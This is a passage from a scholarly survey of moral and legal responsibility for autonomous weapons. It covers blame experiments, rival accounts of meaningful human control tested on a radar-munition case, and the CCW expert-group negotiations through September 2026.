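Kneer and Markus Christen presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with a case based on Sparrow's, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. This does not refute Sparrow, but it suggests that relatives and voters may see no responsibility gap where he does. They might blame the weapon and ask less of the people who sent it.

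The human's role may explain the difference from the car crash. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged a machine's supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the machine worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous. Supervision had the opposite effect on their judgments of everyone else connected with the machine. A supervisor therefore attracts blame that would otherwise go to others, whether or not she has much control.

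For someone who delegates a task, the effect may be the opposite. *Hiding Behind Machines* examined whether people escape punishment by handing a decision to an artificial agent, and its experiment indicated that they can shed guilt more easily this way than by delegating to another person. Perhaps a commander who sends an autonomous weapon is blamed somewhat less, and the operator who has to watch it somewhat more. Nobody seems to have tested both roles in the same military case, so this is conjecture.

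Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?* (2025), asked 628 people in three studies about driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine both acted autonomously. Participants gave more blame to whichever had violated a norm, whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one also reduced the blame for the other. But two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, so blaming one need not reduce the blame for the other. For example, a manufacturer's fault should not excuse an operator who ignored an obvious warning.

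People may also blame an operator for using a veto. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Operators who expect this reaction have a reason to let a doubtful strike go ahead. They could still physically stop it, but that ability would give them less control in practice than the operational definition suggests.

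### Testing tracking and tracing on ordinary judgments

Few experiments on blame had tested the philosophers' conditions. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two that did, with a total of 780 participants. Both concerned medicine rather than weapons. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

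In the first experiment, with 260 participants, whether the nurse was in the loop or on the loop made little difference. Moving the nurse out of the loop had a very large effect (more than 1.39 standard deviations) on the nurse's rating and a smaller one on the ratings of the IT staff and the board. The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions. Whether it did had practically no effect on how responsible participants thought the nurse was. When the system didn't meet the conditions, participants shifted responsibility towards the IT staff and the board, but the effects were fairly small, with a partial eta squared of 0.021 for the staff and 0.034 for the board.

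According to the Delft account, a failure of tracing creates a responsibility gap. The participants instead held the people who had designed and commissioned the system more responsible, much as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks blame enablers for leaving a control gap open. The experiment varied tracking and tracing together, so it cannot show which condition mattered to the participants.

These results bear on Veluwenkamp and colleagues' claim that meaningful human control fits attributions of responsibility best, which they defended partly by appealing to our moral judgments. In this experiment, judgments about the nurse depended heavily on whether the nurse had a part in the decision or could intervene, and hardly at all on tracking and tracing. Tracking and tracing accounted better for judgments about the people further away, who could not intervene when the error occurred. Each conception of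 control therefore seems to capture some of people's judgments.

Some of those judgments are probably mistaken, such as when people put most of the blame on a driver who they think could hardly have avoided the crash. But if proponents dismissed judgments on those grounds, they would need a reason to trust the ones that favour their conception and reject the others. More ratings would not provide that reason, because the dispute is about which ratings are fair.

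## Whether meaningful human control settles responsibility better than the alternatives, 2022 to 2026

Even if the purpose of control over autonomous weapons is to show whom we can hold responsible, another account may serve that purpose better than meaningful human control. Veluwenkamp and colleagues argued for their account of meaningful human control mainly by comparing it with operational control, which nobody has over an off-the-loop weapon. Philosophers, lawyers and military researchers have offered stronger alternatives. Some propose a different conception of control, while others look for a responsible person who need not control what the weapon does.

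*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines meaningful human control over a system as the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible for it. This definition would make the comparison pointless, because any better account of such control would be the right account of meaningful human control. The useful test is therefore whether the two conditions, tracking the relevant moral reasons and tracing the outcome to someone who understands the weapon and her own responsibility for it, settle responsibility better than the alternatives.

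A good account of responsibility for autonomous weapons should meet four criteria:

1. It finds a responsible person in hard cases, if there is one to find.
2. It leads us to blame people only where blame is fair.
3. It tells designers and commanders what to do before anything goes wrong.
4. An army cannot satisfy it on paper alone.

The first two can conflict. If the commander were always to blame, every case would be settled, but careful commanders would be blamed for accidents. Sometimes nobody is to blame, and we should not fault an account for concluding that.

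### Which reasons a weapon should follow

The tracking condition does not specify what kind of reason a system has to respond to. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of near and distant reasons does not settle which kind is meant, since people can be wrong about their reasons at any point on it. A driver may be wrong about whether turning right leads to the exit, or about whether getting home early will help her career.

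The difference between a commander's intention and her normative reasons matters to engineers. In version A of the radar case, the commander may believe the area has no civilian radars and intend to hit whatever transmits. A munition that followed her intention would destroy the civilian radar, while one that followed her normative reasons would spare it, because the fact that the radar is civilian counts against the strike whether or not she knows it.

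Veluwenkamp argues that only normative reasons can be the right reasons for a weapon to track, and he appeals to the theories of responsibility from which the tracking condition comes. Addicts respond to motivating reasons, since they act on their beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they do not respond to the good reasons they have to stop. If a weapon needs the same kind of responsiveness, it has to track the facts that count for or against a strike.

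This seems right, but it makes it harder to say who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has meaningful human control over it because it responds to her reasons. But it responds only to her motivating reasons. She also has strong normative reasons not to use it, and neither she nor the weapon acts on them. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon may therefore be outside meaningful human control, even though she is clearly to blame. Proponents can answer that she understands the reasons against the attack and would have acted on them in other circumstances, for instance if a military lawyer had been standing next to her. That would be enough for guidance control, but it is control over her own decision and doesn't depend on how the weapon behaves after launch.

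He also finds that the tracking condition depends on a disputed claim in moral theory. According to many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that everyone has the same ones. A munition that responds to the reason to spare a civilian radar would then be responding equally to the reasons of the commander, the programmer, the minister and a passer-by, so tracking could not help identify which of them is responsible. Proponents who want it to help have to hold that some reasons belong to particular people, as a commander's duty to check her own search area seems to. They could instead use tracing to identify the responsible person, but tracking would then contribute less to attributing responsibility than they have claimed.

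Reasons may also fail to settle what a weapon should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that a system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result, but that the weighing does not always favour one option. He argues that this is a problem for both conditions. For example, a munition might detect two enemy radars, one protecting an airfield and the other a bridge, when neither is clearly the more important target. Whichever it hits, it has responded to a good reason, but no reason explains why it hit that one and not the other, so the commander cannot give one to the crew's relatives either.

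This is probably less serious for responsibility than for design. A commander who knows that the munition always takes the nearer radar is answerable for relying on that rule, just as she would be for relying on a coin toss. Responsibility becomes a problem if a programmer chose the rule and nobody told her.

Kozlovski also explains why an army cannot satisfy tracing just by naming someone. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, it would not have been enough to designate the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible person. That person needs the right training, and the system has to make it technically feasible for her to act on her responsibility. This is an advantage over a register of people who take the blame. But the Delft framework deliberately leaves open whether she needs expert knowledge of how the system works inside or only has to know how it usually behaves. An army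 could choose the easier standard and issue certificates after a short briefing.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood rejects the tracking condition because we control many things that do not respond to moral reasons. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C), and it heats or cools the room accordingly. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may become ill if the room is too cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason.

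Wood answers the objection that a thermostat is merely automatic by imagining a more sophisticated one, which senses how warm he feels and learns to judge this better. On the day of the meeting he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. He can change the setting only early in the morning, and he forgot to. Wood thinks the thermostat is still under his meaningful control and that he has simply failed in a duty to his colleague.

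Proponents can reply that the condition applies to the thermostat and its owner together. Together they could have responded to the colleague's condition, since Wood would have changed the setting if he had remembered. Fischer and Ravizza do not require people to act on every good reason, so someone who forgets can still have guidance control and deserve blame. But if the colleague announces his visit at noon, nobody can change the setting. The system cannot respond to this reason, but the thermostat is working exactly as before, and most people would still say that Wood controls it.

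However, they would be talking about control over the thermostat, not over the colleague's health. Wood himself similarly accepts that a person who uses a risky tool may control the tool without controlling the outcome. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air does not control where each bullet lands, but he controls the gun and is using it with gross negligence. Wood argues that if control required more than this, a gust of wind could take it away.

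Sparrow asked who is responsible for the deaths, which are an outcome. The thermostat example shows that people can control things that track no moral reasons, but not that controlling a tool makes someone responsible for whatever it does. Wood also needs to claim that people are responsible for the results of risks they knowingly take. The claim is plausible, but Matthias and Sparrow did not accept it for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict.

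The Delft philosophers doubt that autonomous weapons could track the reasoning that international law requires. Wood also objects to this, writing that no law requires a weapon to reason, since weapons do not make decisions. He is right about the law, but tracking can be consistent with it, because a commander and her staff can do the reasoning, provided the weapon then behaves as they concluded it should.

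### Limits set before launch

Wood's own account puts control in the preparation for an attack. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. Only the policy loop needs a human. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. The commander can limit the weapon further by choosing where and when to use it, which sensors must agree before it attacks, and which markings it must never attack.

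Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander should not use it near a building site, but she might use it in farmland at night, when the farmers are likely to be asleep and the enemy's tanks are still in the fields. Wood holds that she was in control even if it hits a bulldozer. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting, knowing that civilians might be inside.

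Wood requires the commander to know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to restrict it accordingly. This is close to the first half of tracing. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because people would no longer be setting the rules. He therefore avoids the problem that Matthias started with, rather than solving it, by leaving out the machines that cause it.

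This advice is more useful to commanders than the tracking condition. With the radar munition, they would know to shorten the search, reduce the area and load a list of civilian signals. Such limits are also hard to fake, since a munition with fuel for ten minutes cannot search for forty. But Wood does not specify how narrow the limits have to be. The commander in version A did set limits, and people disagree about whether they were narrow enough. Wood also assumes that states and manufacturers act in good faith, so his account offers little protection against an army that deliberately sets loose limits.

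Wood calls weapons used in this way will-extending systems, which carry out what someone has already decided. He contrasts them with will-offloading systems, which make a recommendation that a person then defers to. His main example is decision-support software for choosing targets. He thinks that people who simply defer to it control nothing, even if they approve every strike. A weapon that is off the loop can therefore be under better control than a system with a human in the loop, which fits what the Israeli officers reported about Lavender.

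The distinction depends more on how people use a system than on what kind of system it is. Wood partly accepts this, since he says that design and training affect whether decision-support software improves a person's judgment or replaces it. A commander who lets a planning program choose the search area for the radar munition, and approves it without looking at the map, has offloaded her will before a will-extending weapon takes off. Offloading does not remove responsibility either. If she knows she is relying on the program and could have checked it, we can blame her for not checking.

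### Accepting responsibility for a gamble

Another approach is to look for someone who has accepted responsibility for the outcome, rather than someone who had control over it. Defenders of this approach call the acceptance a "moral gambit". Someone who designs, builds or deploys an autonomous weapon knows that it may do things nobody has predicted. She does her best to prevent them, and accepts in advance that she will be morally responsible for whatever happens. Nobody may order her to accept this responsibility, and it does not come with a rank. She has to understand the risk and take any later blame as a judgment on her own character.

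These requirements distinguish the gambit from Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, which someone signs because of the office she holds. The gambit's defenders object that such responsibility is only nominal and may create scapegoats. They also say that, to make the gamble fair, an army should buy systems whose workings people can interpret, keep records of how the systems were developed, and ensure that those who decide to use them understand both the technology and the place where they will use it.

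They do not allow the gambit for lethal weapons, because nobody may gamble with other people's lives. Even if soldiers have given up their right not to be killed, they did so on the understanding that an enemy would kill them intentionally, not by losing a bet. Whether a weapon counts as lethal depends on its purpose, so one meant to destroy equipment is non-lethal even though it might kill someone by accident. The gambit could therefore be allowed for the radar munition, if the army has reduced the danger to radar crews as far as possible. But Sparrow was worried about deaths, and the gambit only provides another reason to ban weapons meant to kill people.

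Accepting responsibility may also achieve little. If two commanders launch the same munition with the same knowledge of the risk, and one accepts responsibility for anything that goes wrong while the other refuses it, it would be strange to blame only the first. Blame is fair because both knowingly took the risk. If no amount of care could have prevented a wrongful strike, the first commander deserves blame no more than the officer who signs a register, though she may be more willing to explain and apologise.

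### Sharing responsibility among those who knew

Miller (2025) bases responsibility directly on what people knew or should have known. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon does if they deploy it when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable and could be terrible. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information bear this responsibility jointly with them, which Miller calls collective responsibility. He adds a precautionary principle that applies because even the designers may not understand how an AI system works, which makes it hard to know whether a weapon will comply with the laws of war. People who deploy it despite that danger are responsible for the results.

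Miller can therefore find responsible people in cases where nobody controls the outcome. "Should know" also covers a commander who deliberately avoids finding out. But having the information is not enough for blame. Suppose one of the munition's engineers reported that it could not recognise civilian radars, and her managers overruled her. She had the same information as they did, but it would be unfair to blame her because she did what she could. To exclude her, Miller has to consider what each person was able to do, which is a question about control over a decision rather than over the weapon.

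Miller also separates two senses of "meaningful" that the phrase "meaningful human control" tends to combine. Control can be meaningful because it is effective, or because a morally responsible person exercises it rightly. A callous commander with a reliable munition has control only in the first sense. Miller thinks unpredictability reduces effective control by degrees and does not always destroy it. How much control is left depends on the size of the warhead, the range, the quality of the sensor data and whether the weapon can learn during a mission. How much is enough also depends on how close civilians are and what is at stake in the war.

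Unlike Sparrow, Miller can object to a weapon without appealing to a responsibility gap. He would prohibit off-the-loop weapons and allow some on-the-loop weapons under strict conditions. Computers cannot recognise moral properties, so programmers have to give them physical substitutes, such as the colour of a uniform or, in the radar case, a radio signal. On his account, the army can be wrong to use the munition in version A even if people are responsible for what it does.

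### Command in place of control

Some researchers in Australia prefer to speak of command rather than control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers weapons that act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for anyone to follow. She models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before sending out a weapon. It would describe the weapon and set out where it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the legal limits, the risks the commander is willing to take, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the weapon must keep.

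Devitt proposes that a commander authorise an autonomous system's actions before deployment, in an "advance control directive". The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, using simulations that could slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds until people can follow each decision, or speed up an underwater patrol on which nothing happens for days. According to Devitt, the commander is morally responsible only if she decided freely, knew the circumstances and was capable of acting on her decision. She is not responsible if others gave her partial information to suit their own purposes.

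The medical comparison also has a weakness, which Devitt acknowledges. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect what happens to patients, because real illnesses do not develop as people imagined. She hopes that machines are easier to plan for, since people can limit what a machine does and it will not change its mind. Still, an army can complete a long document for a commander to sign without much thought. The simulations are a better safeguard, because a commander who has watched the munition dive onto a civilian radar twenty times in simulation will understand what she is signing.

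In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a different proposal. They start from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. They take meaningful human control to be direct oversight with a power to intervene, so they think "control" conflicts with the point of autonomy. Their criticism therefore applies to operational control, but hardly at all to tracking and tracing. A machine that serves the commander's purpose without step-by-step instructions is responding to what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call a distant reason.

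They illustrate their proposal with an invented story. An unmanned ground vehicle has to take a badly wounded soldier to a field hospital, and the commander chooses one of three routes it offers. She tells it to prioritize concealment over speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends her a message but has no radio contact, so it takes the detour on its own. When the message reaches her, she approves.

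Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success, since she would have wanted a human driver to do the same. But if the soldier had died because of the detour, it would be harder to say who was responsible, because the vehicle went beyond the limit the commander had set. A human driver could explain his decision and take the blame for it. Hepworth and colleagues instead rely on existing doctrine and regulation to ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit. A unit can investigate and explain what happened, but Sparrow wanted to know which person we may justly blame.

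The story also shows how the two proposals differ. Devitt's machine may take only the actions that the commander has authorised. If the radar munition had the freedom of Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle, it might leave the search area because an enemy radar was transmitting just outside it. The careful choice of an area without civilian radars would then no longer protect anyone.

### What the law can do

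The legal doctrine of command responsibility does not fit version A, though it seems made for this problem. It requires that a superior had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The doctrine could apply one level higher, for example to a general who knew that the commander was deliberately attacking civilian radars and did nothing. It could apply to the commander herself only if the law began to treat weapons as subordinates and she had reason to know what the munition was going to do. "Effective control" here means the practical ability to prevent or punish, which is much closer to the ordinary notion of control than tracking and tracing are.

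A state's responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the laws of war. But someone must show that the attack was unlawful. If the commander's staff took all feasible precautions, the loss of the radar may have been a lawful accident, and the state then owes nothing.

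Rebecca Crootof wants to close this gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. In 2016 she argued that autonomous weapons could cause something that looks like a war crime without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for such violations. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. The owner of the radar would then receive compensation even if the commander had been careful.

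Because liability of this kind assigns no blame, it cannot blame anyone unfairly. It would also give states a reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes. But it is still a proposal, and a rich state might pay and carry on as before. Amoroso and Tamburrini's point about criminal trials also applies, because payment is not a condemnation of what happened.

### The radar case under each account

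Tracking and tracing, Himmelreich's robust tracking control and Wood's limits are competing accounts of control. Devitt leaves the meaning of "control" open, but her directive would work much like Wood's limits. The moral gambit, Miller's joint responsibility, state responsibility and war torts assign responsibility without requiring control over the strike. Command responsibility requires control over people rather than over the strike. Hepworth and colleagues replace control over the machine with a chain of command that includes the machine.

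The verdict on version A depends on what the commander did and knew. She may have been careful and had her staff search for civilian radars, and they had good reason to think there were none. She may have been careless and never checked. Or her staff may have wrongly told her that the munition recognises civilian radars, while its engineers knew that it does not but thought its use was not their concern. None of the authors discusses this case, so the verdicts are inferences from their general views.

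| Account | Careful commander | Careless commander | Misinformed commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | In control if a new civilian radar was unlikely; has to answer, but is not to blame | Tracking fails, yet she is to blame for the launch | Tracing fails, so there is a responsibility gap |
| Robust tracking control | Answers for the risk, not for this radar | To blame for the risk | In control, but her ignorance probably excuses her |
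| Wood's limits | In control; the strike was bad luck | In control, but negligent | Not in control, because she does not know the weapon |
| Moral gambit | Responsible if she freely accepted the risk | Negligent; took no informed gamble | Took no informed gamble |
| Miller's joint responsibility | Falls mainly on those who fielded a weapon nobody can stop | She has a large share | The engineers have a share; so does she if she should have known |
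| Devitt's directive | Responsible for what she authorised | To blame for a badly prepared directive | Not responsible if others misled her |
| Hepworth and colleagues' command | The unit is accountable | The unit is accountable | The unit is accountable |
| Command responsibility | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| State responsibility | The state owes nothing if the attack was lawful | The state pays for the missing precautions | The state pays if it should have informed her |
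| War torts | The state pays | The state pays | The state pays |

On nearly every account that deals with individual blame, the careless commander is blameworthy, and on most of them the careful one is not, so these cases give us little reason to prefer tracking and tracing. The careless commander is even a slight problem for that account. Nobody looked for civilian radars, so the system could not respond to the reason to spare them, and the munition was not under meaningful human control. Yet she is plainly to blame. Proponents can say that she had guidance control over her own decision to launch, but if this is enough for blame, then her responsibility does not depend on meaningful human control over the munition.

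Tracking and tracing are most useful in the case of the misinformed commander, provided that someone applies them before the launch. An army that takes tracing seriously has to ask who both understands the munition and knows that she may have to answer for what it does. It would find that the commander does not understand the munition and that the engineers do not think they are responsible. Wood's and Devitt's requirements would also reveal the commander's ignorance, but they focus less on how the engineers see their own role. The legal routes apply only after someone has been harmed.

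After the strike, tracing is much less useful. The board of inquiry can use it to conclude that there is a responsibility gap, whereas Miller could point to the engineers who knew about the defect and kept quiet. Proponents might adopt his answer, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks in effect do when they blame enablers for leaving a control gap open, but then the engineers are responsible because meaningful human control was missing, not because they had it.

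Tracking and tracing also give commanders less definite instructions than Wood's limits or Devitt's directive. They are harder to satisfy on paper alone than a register of signatures, but easier than a limit built into the munition. When everyone has been careful, they provide nothing for the owner of the radar, whereas war torts would at least pay for a new one. The claim that meaningful human control fits the purpose best is therefore most convincing for checking beforehand whether anybody is in a position to answer for a weapon. That check is valuable largely because the army can then brief the commander, or keep the munition on the ground, before it does any harm.

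## Control, judgment and responsibility in government texts, 2018 to 2026

Governments have argued over the same words as the philosophers, but their choice affects which weapons an army may use. Most of the argument took place in a group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus. Some delegations wanted a rule about human control and others preferred one about human judgment, while almost all could agree on human responsibility. The charge of changing the topic therefore applies to politics too, because a government that promises only that somebody will be responsible may be free to field weapons that a promise of control would have ruled out. Version A of the radar case, in which nobody can recall the munition, is a good test of this.

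### Intent and responsibility, 2018 to 2020

The United States set out its view in an August 2018 working paper for the group, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It argued that the key issue was whether machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that control over the weapon was at most a means to that end. If a more autonomous weapon hits the intended target more reliably, it serves the commander better, even though she has less control over it after launch.

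The American standard resembles the tracking condition, since the weapon has to respond to what people want from it. But an intention is only what Veluwenkamp calls a motivating reason. The munition in version A attacked what the commander had set it to attack, yet she presumably did not intend to destroy a civilian radar. Under the American standard, the strike was therefore an unintended engagement, which armies should make less likely by testing weapons and training their users. That is a reason to improve the munition or shorten its search, but not to forbid it. The commander would answer for the launch under the law of war, which the paper takes as given. Without that law, the callous commander who wants to hit every radar in the area would have nothing to answer for, because the munition does exactly what she intends.

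In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles. The United States helped draft them and has cited them ever since, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Under the second principle, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The word "control" appears in the fourth, which calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. "Command and control" is the ordinary military term for who gives orders to whom, and an army can have such a chain without being able to stop a munition in flight.

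States could agree on the second principle partly because it can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is only that a machine cannot be accountable, which hardly anyone disputes. The stronger reading is that an army may not use a weapon unless some person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. This is close to Sparrow's first premise and might rule out many weapons. The principles do not settle which reading is right, and most governments have acted as if the chain of command is enough under either reading.

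A year later, the United States made this explicit in a statement to the group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), which proposed several general practices to ensure accountability, beginning with a clear operational chain of command. Version A has such a chain, in which the commander answers to her superiors and the state answers for her. If her staff wrongly told her that the munition recognises civilian radars, we can still tell from the chain who gave the order, but not whether it would be fair to blame her.

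### The Red Cross on deactivation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a much more restrictive position in May 2021. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons against human beings. For all others it recommended four kinds of limit:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
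- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on how people and machines interact, to ensure effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation

The last limit excludes version A. The munition probably also fails the first limit, because its sensor responds to any radar and the commander wants to hit only military ones. Whether it fails the third depends on what her staff could have known about the area. The operator in version B can intervene in time to stop the strike, but he hardly provides effective supervision when he has only eight seconds and a target symbol.

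The ICRC's concern is that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon starts something whose result she does not choose. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it again warned that users probably will not know what their weapon will strike, or when and where. That would be just as true if an officer had accepted responsibility for every launch. The ICRC's position does not rest on a responsibility gap, since those who plan and carry out an attack have legal duties whatever weapon they use, and the commander would have to answer for hers.

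### The American directive since 2023

The Department of Defense replaced its 2012 directive in January 2023 and kept the central clause on appropriate levels of human judgment. A weapon must now complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. The new version also applies the Department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. In May 2026 the Lieber Institute piece still treated this version as current policy.

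Mako and Al-Thani write there that, in practice, commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override a system when necessary. The directive does not make this a general rule, since it treats weapons with an override as only one kind of autonomous weapon. Version A could therefore be lawful under American policy. Senior officials would still have to approve the munition. If it used artificial intelligence, the principle on deactivation could give them a reason to refuse, although a munition that dives onto a transmitting radar is behaving as its designers intended.

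The appropriate level of judgment varies with the system and the mission. Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a defence against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city. The reviewers could apply the same reasoning to the radar munition and approve it only for use in deserts. If it then destroyed a civilian radar, the commander would answer for whether she had used it with appropriate care, and the officials would answer for having approved it.

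### A phrase that moved around the draft

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised it after each round. Its central phrase combined judgment and control. The November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. How this would affect version A depends on what "context-appropriate" means. A state could argue that in an empty desert the commander exercises enough control by setting the area and time. That argument would be much weaker near an airport.

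Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the ICRC among those who supported the phrase in 2025. Austria and Belgium preferred the word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. Even some supporters doubted that it described existing law. In a United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate says it is not an existing norm of humanitarian law and asks for it to be moved to another section.

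The chair did move the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft of 18 December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), required such judgement and control in the use of these weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he moved the phrase because one part of the draft restated existing obligations and the next set out obligations specific to autonomous weapons. A treaty with the phrase in its new place would add to the law, but until there was such a treaty, the move made it easier for a state to say that it had no duty of control.

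At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. These are standards for a person's conduct, much like those a court uses to decide whether someone was negligent. In version A, a careful commander meets them and a careless one does not, although the munition is the same in both cases and nobody can recall it. The proposal is therefore much more useful for deciding whom to blame than for deciding which weapons to build.

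Most other delegations were moving in the opposite direction. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) reported that by the end of that week, the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft had grown from over 40 to over 70. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Sparrow also assumed that responsibility requires control, but this does not make responsibility the purpose of control.

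### "Human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment"

The experts' last session began on 31 August 2026. The draft before them listed what human judgment and control involved. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the requirements as a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements; a rule that only a human could change the mission; and an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Version A fails the last requirement, unless shooting down one's own munition counts as neutralising it.

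The chair then suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, shows why delegates cared about the order. In the old order, "human" applies to both nouns. Israel's delegate said that the pairing strongly suggested ongoing human control over the system, whereas people could also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain's delegate welcomed the new order because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. The others would presumably include technical limits, such as a fuel tank that lasts 40 minutes. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both words. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one, since the text still made clear that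 humans exercise the control.

Singapore objected to another proposal, apparently Ireland's, that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate took this to imply constant human control, which he thought contradicted the notion of autonomy. He also thought constant control was impossible in practice, since an air defence system may have only seconds to deal with an incoming threat, too little time for a human to intervene meaningfully.

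The ICRC's delegate proposed a middle position. She said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, but that it does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Controlling effects is more demanding than carrying out an intention, because a commander can intend something without being able to foresee what will happen. The requirement is also closer to Himmelreich's account than to the Delft one, since it is about outcomes. In version A the commander can limit the effects to 100 square kilometres and a single dive, but she can anticipate only that the munition will hit something that transmits.

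The same delegate insisted that all the listed measures were obligatory, though their details could vary. Canada's delegate did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh's delegate worried that expressions such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. Whether every measure is obligatory matters more for the radar munition than the order of the nouns, because if states may choose among the measures, they could set a tight search area instead of providing for deactivation. The ICRC pointed out that even the limits on area and duration had no figures, so each state would decide whether 40 minutes was too long.

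Several delegates also explained why they wanted human control. Panama's delegate said one reason was to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon broke humanitarian law or committed a war crime. This strongly supports Veluwenkamp and colleagues' position, but she gave it as a further reason, after warning against crossing a moral red line and arguing that the rules on distinction and proportionality require human reasoning. Britain's delegate said that humans maintain legal accountability for a system and then give effect to it through measures of control. In her account control serves accountability, though she seems to have meant a commander's duty to obey the law more than the blame that follows a breach.

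### What the experts adopted in September

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September (Permanent Mission of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). Presenting the report to other diplomats the following week, in den Bosch listed elements that require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law, specify how people exercise them, and set out measures on responsibility and accountability. His summary is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group agreed on the elements, which are not a treaty, without deciding whether a treaty should follow.

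They do cover weapons like the radar munition. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the group's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. The description covers a weapon if people give it only a class of targets, such as "whatever transmits on these frequencies", and the weapon determines which objects in that class to attack. It excludes a weapon if personnel have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

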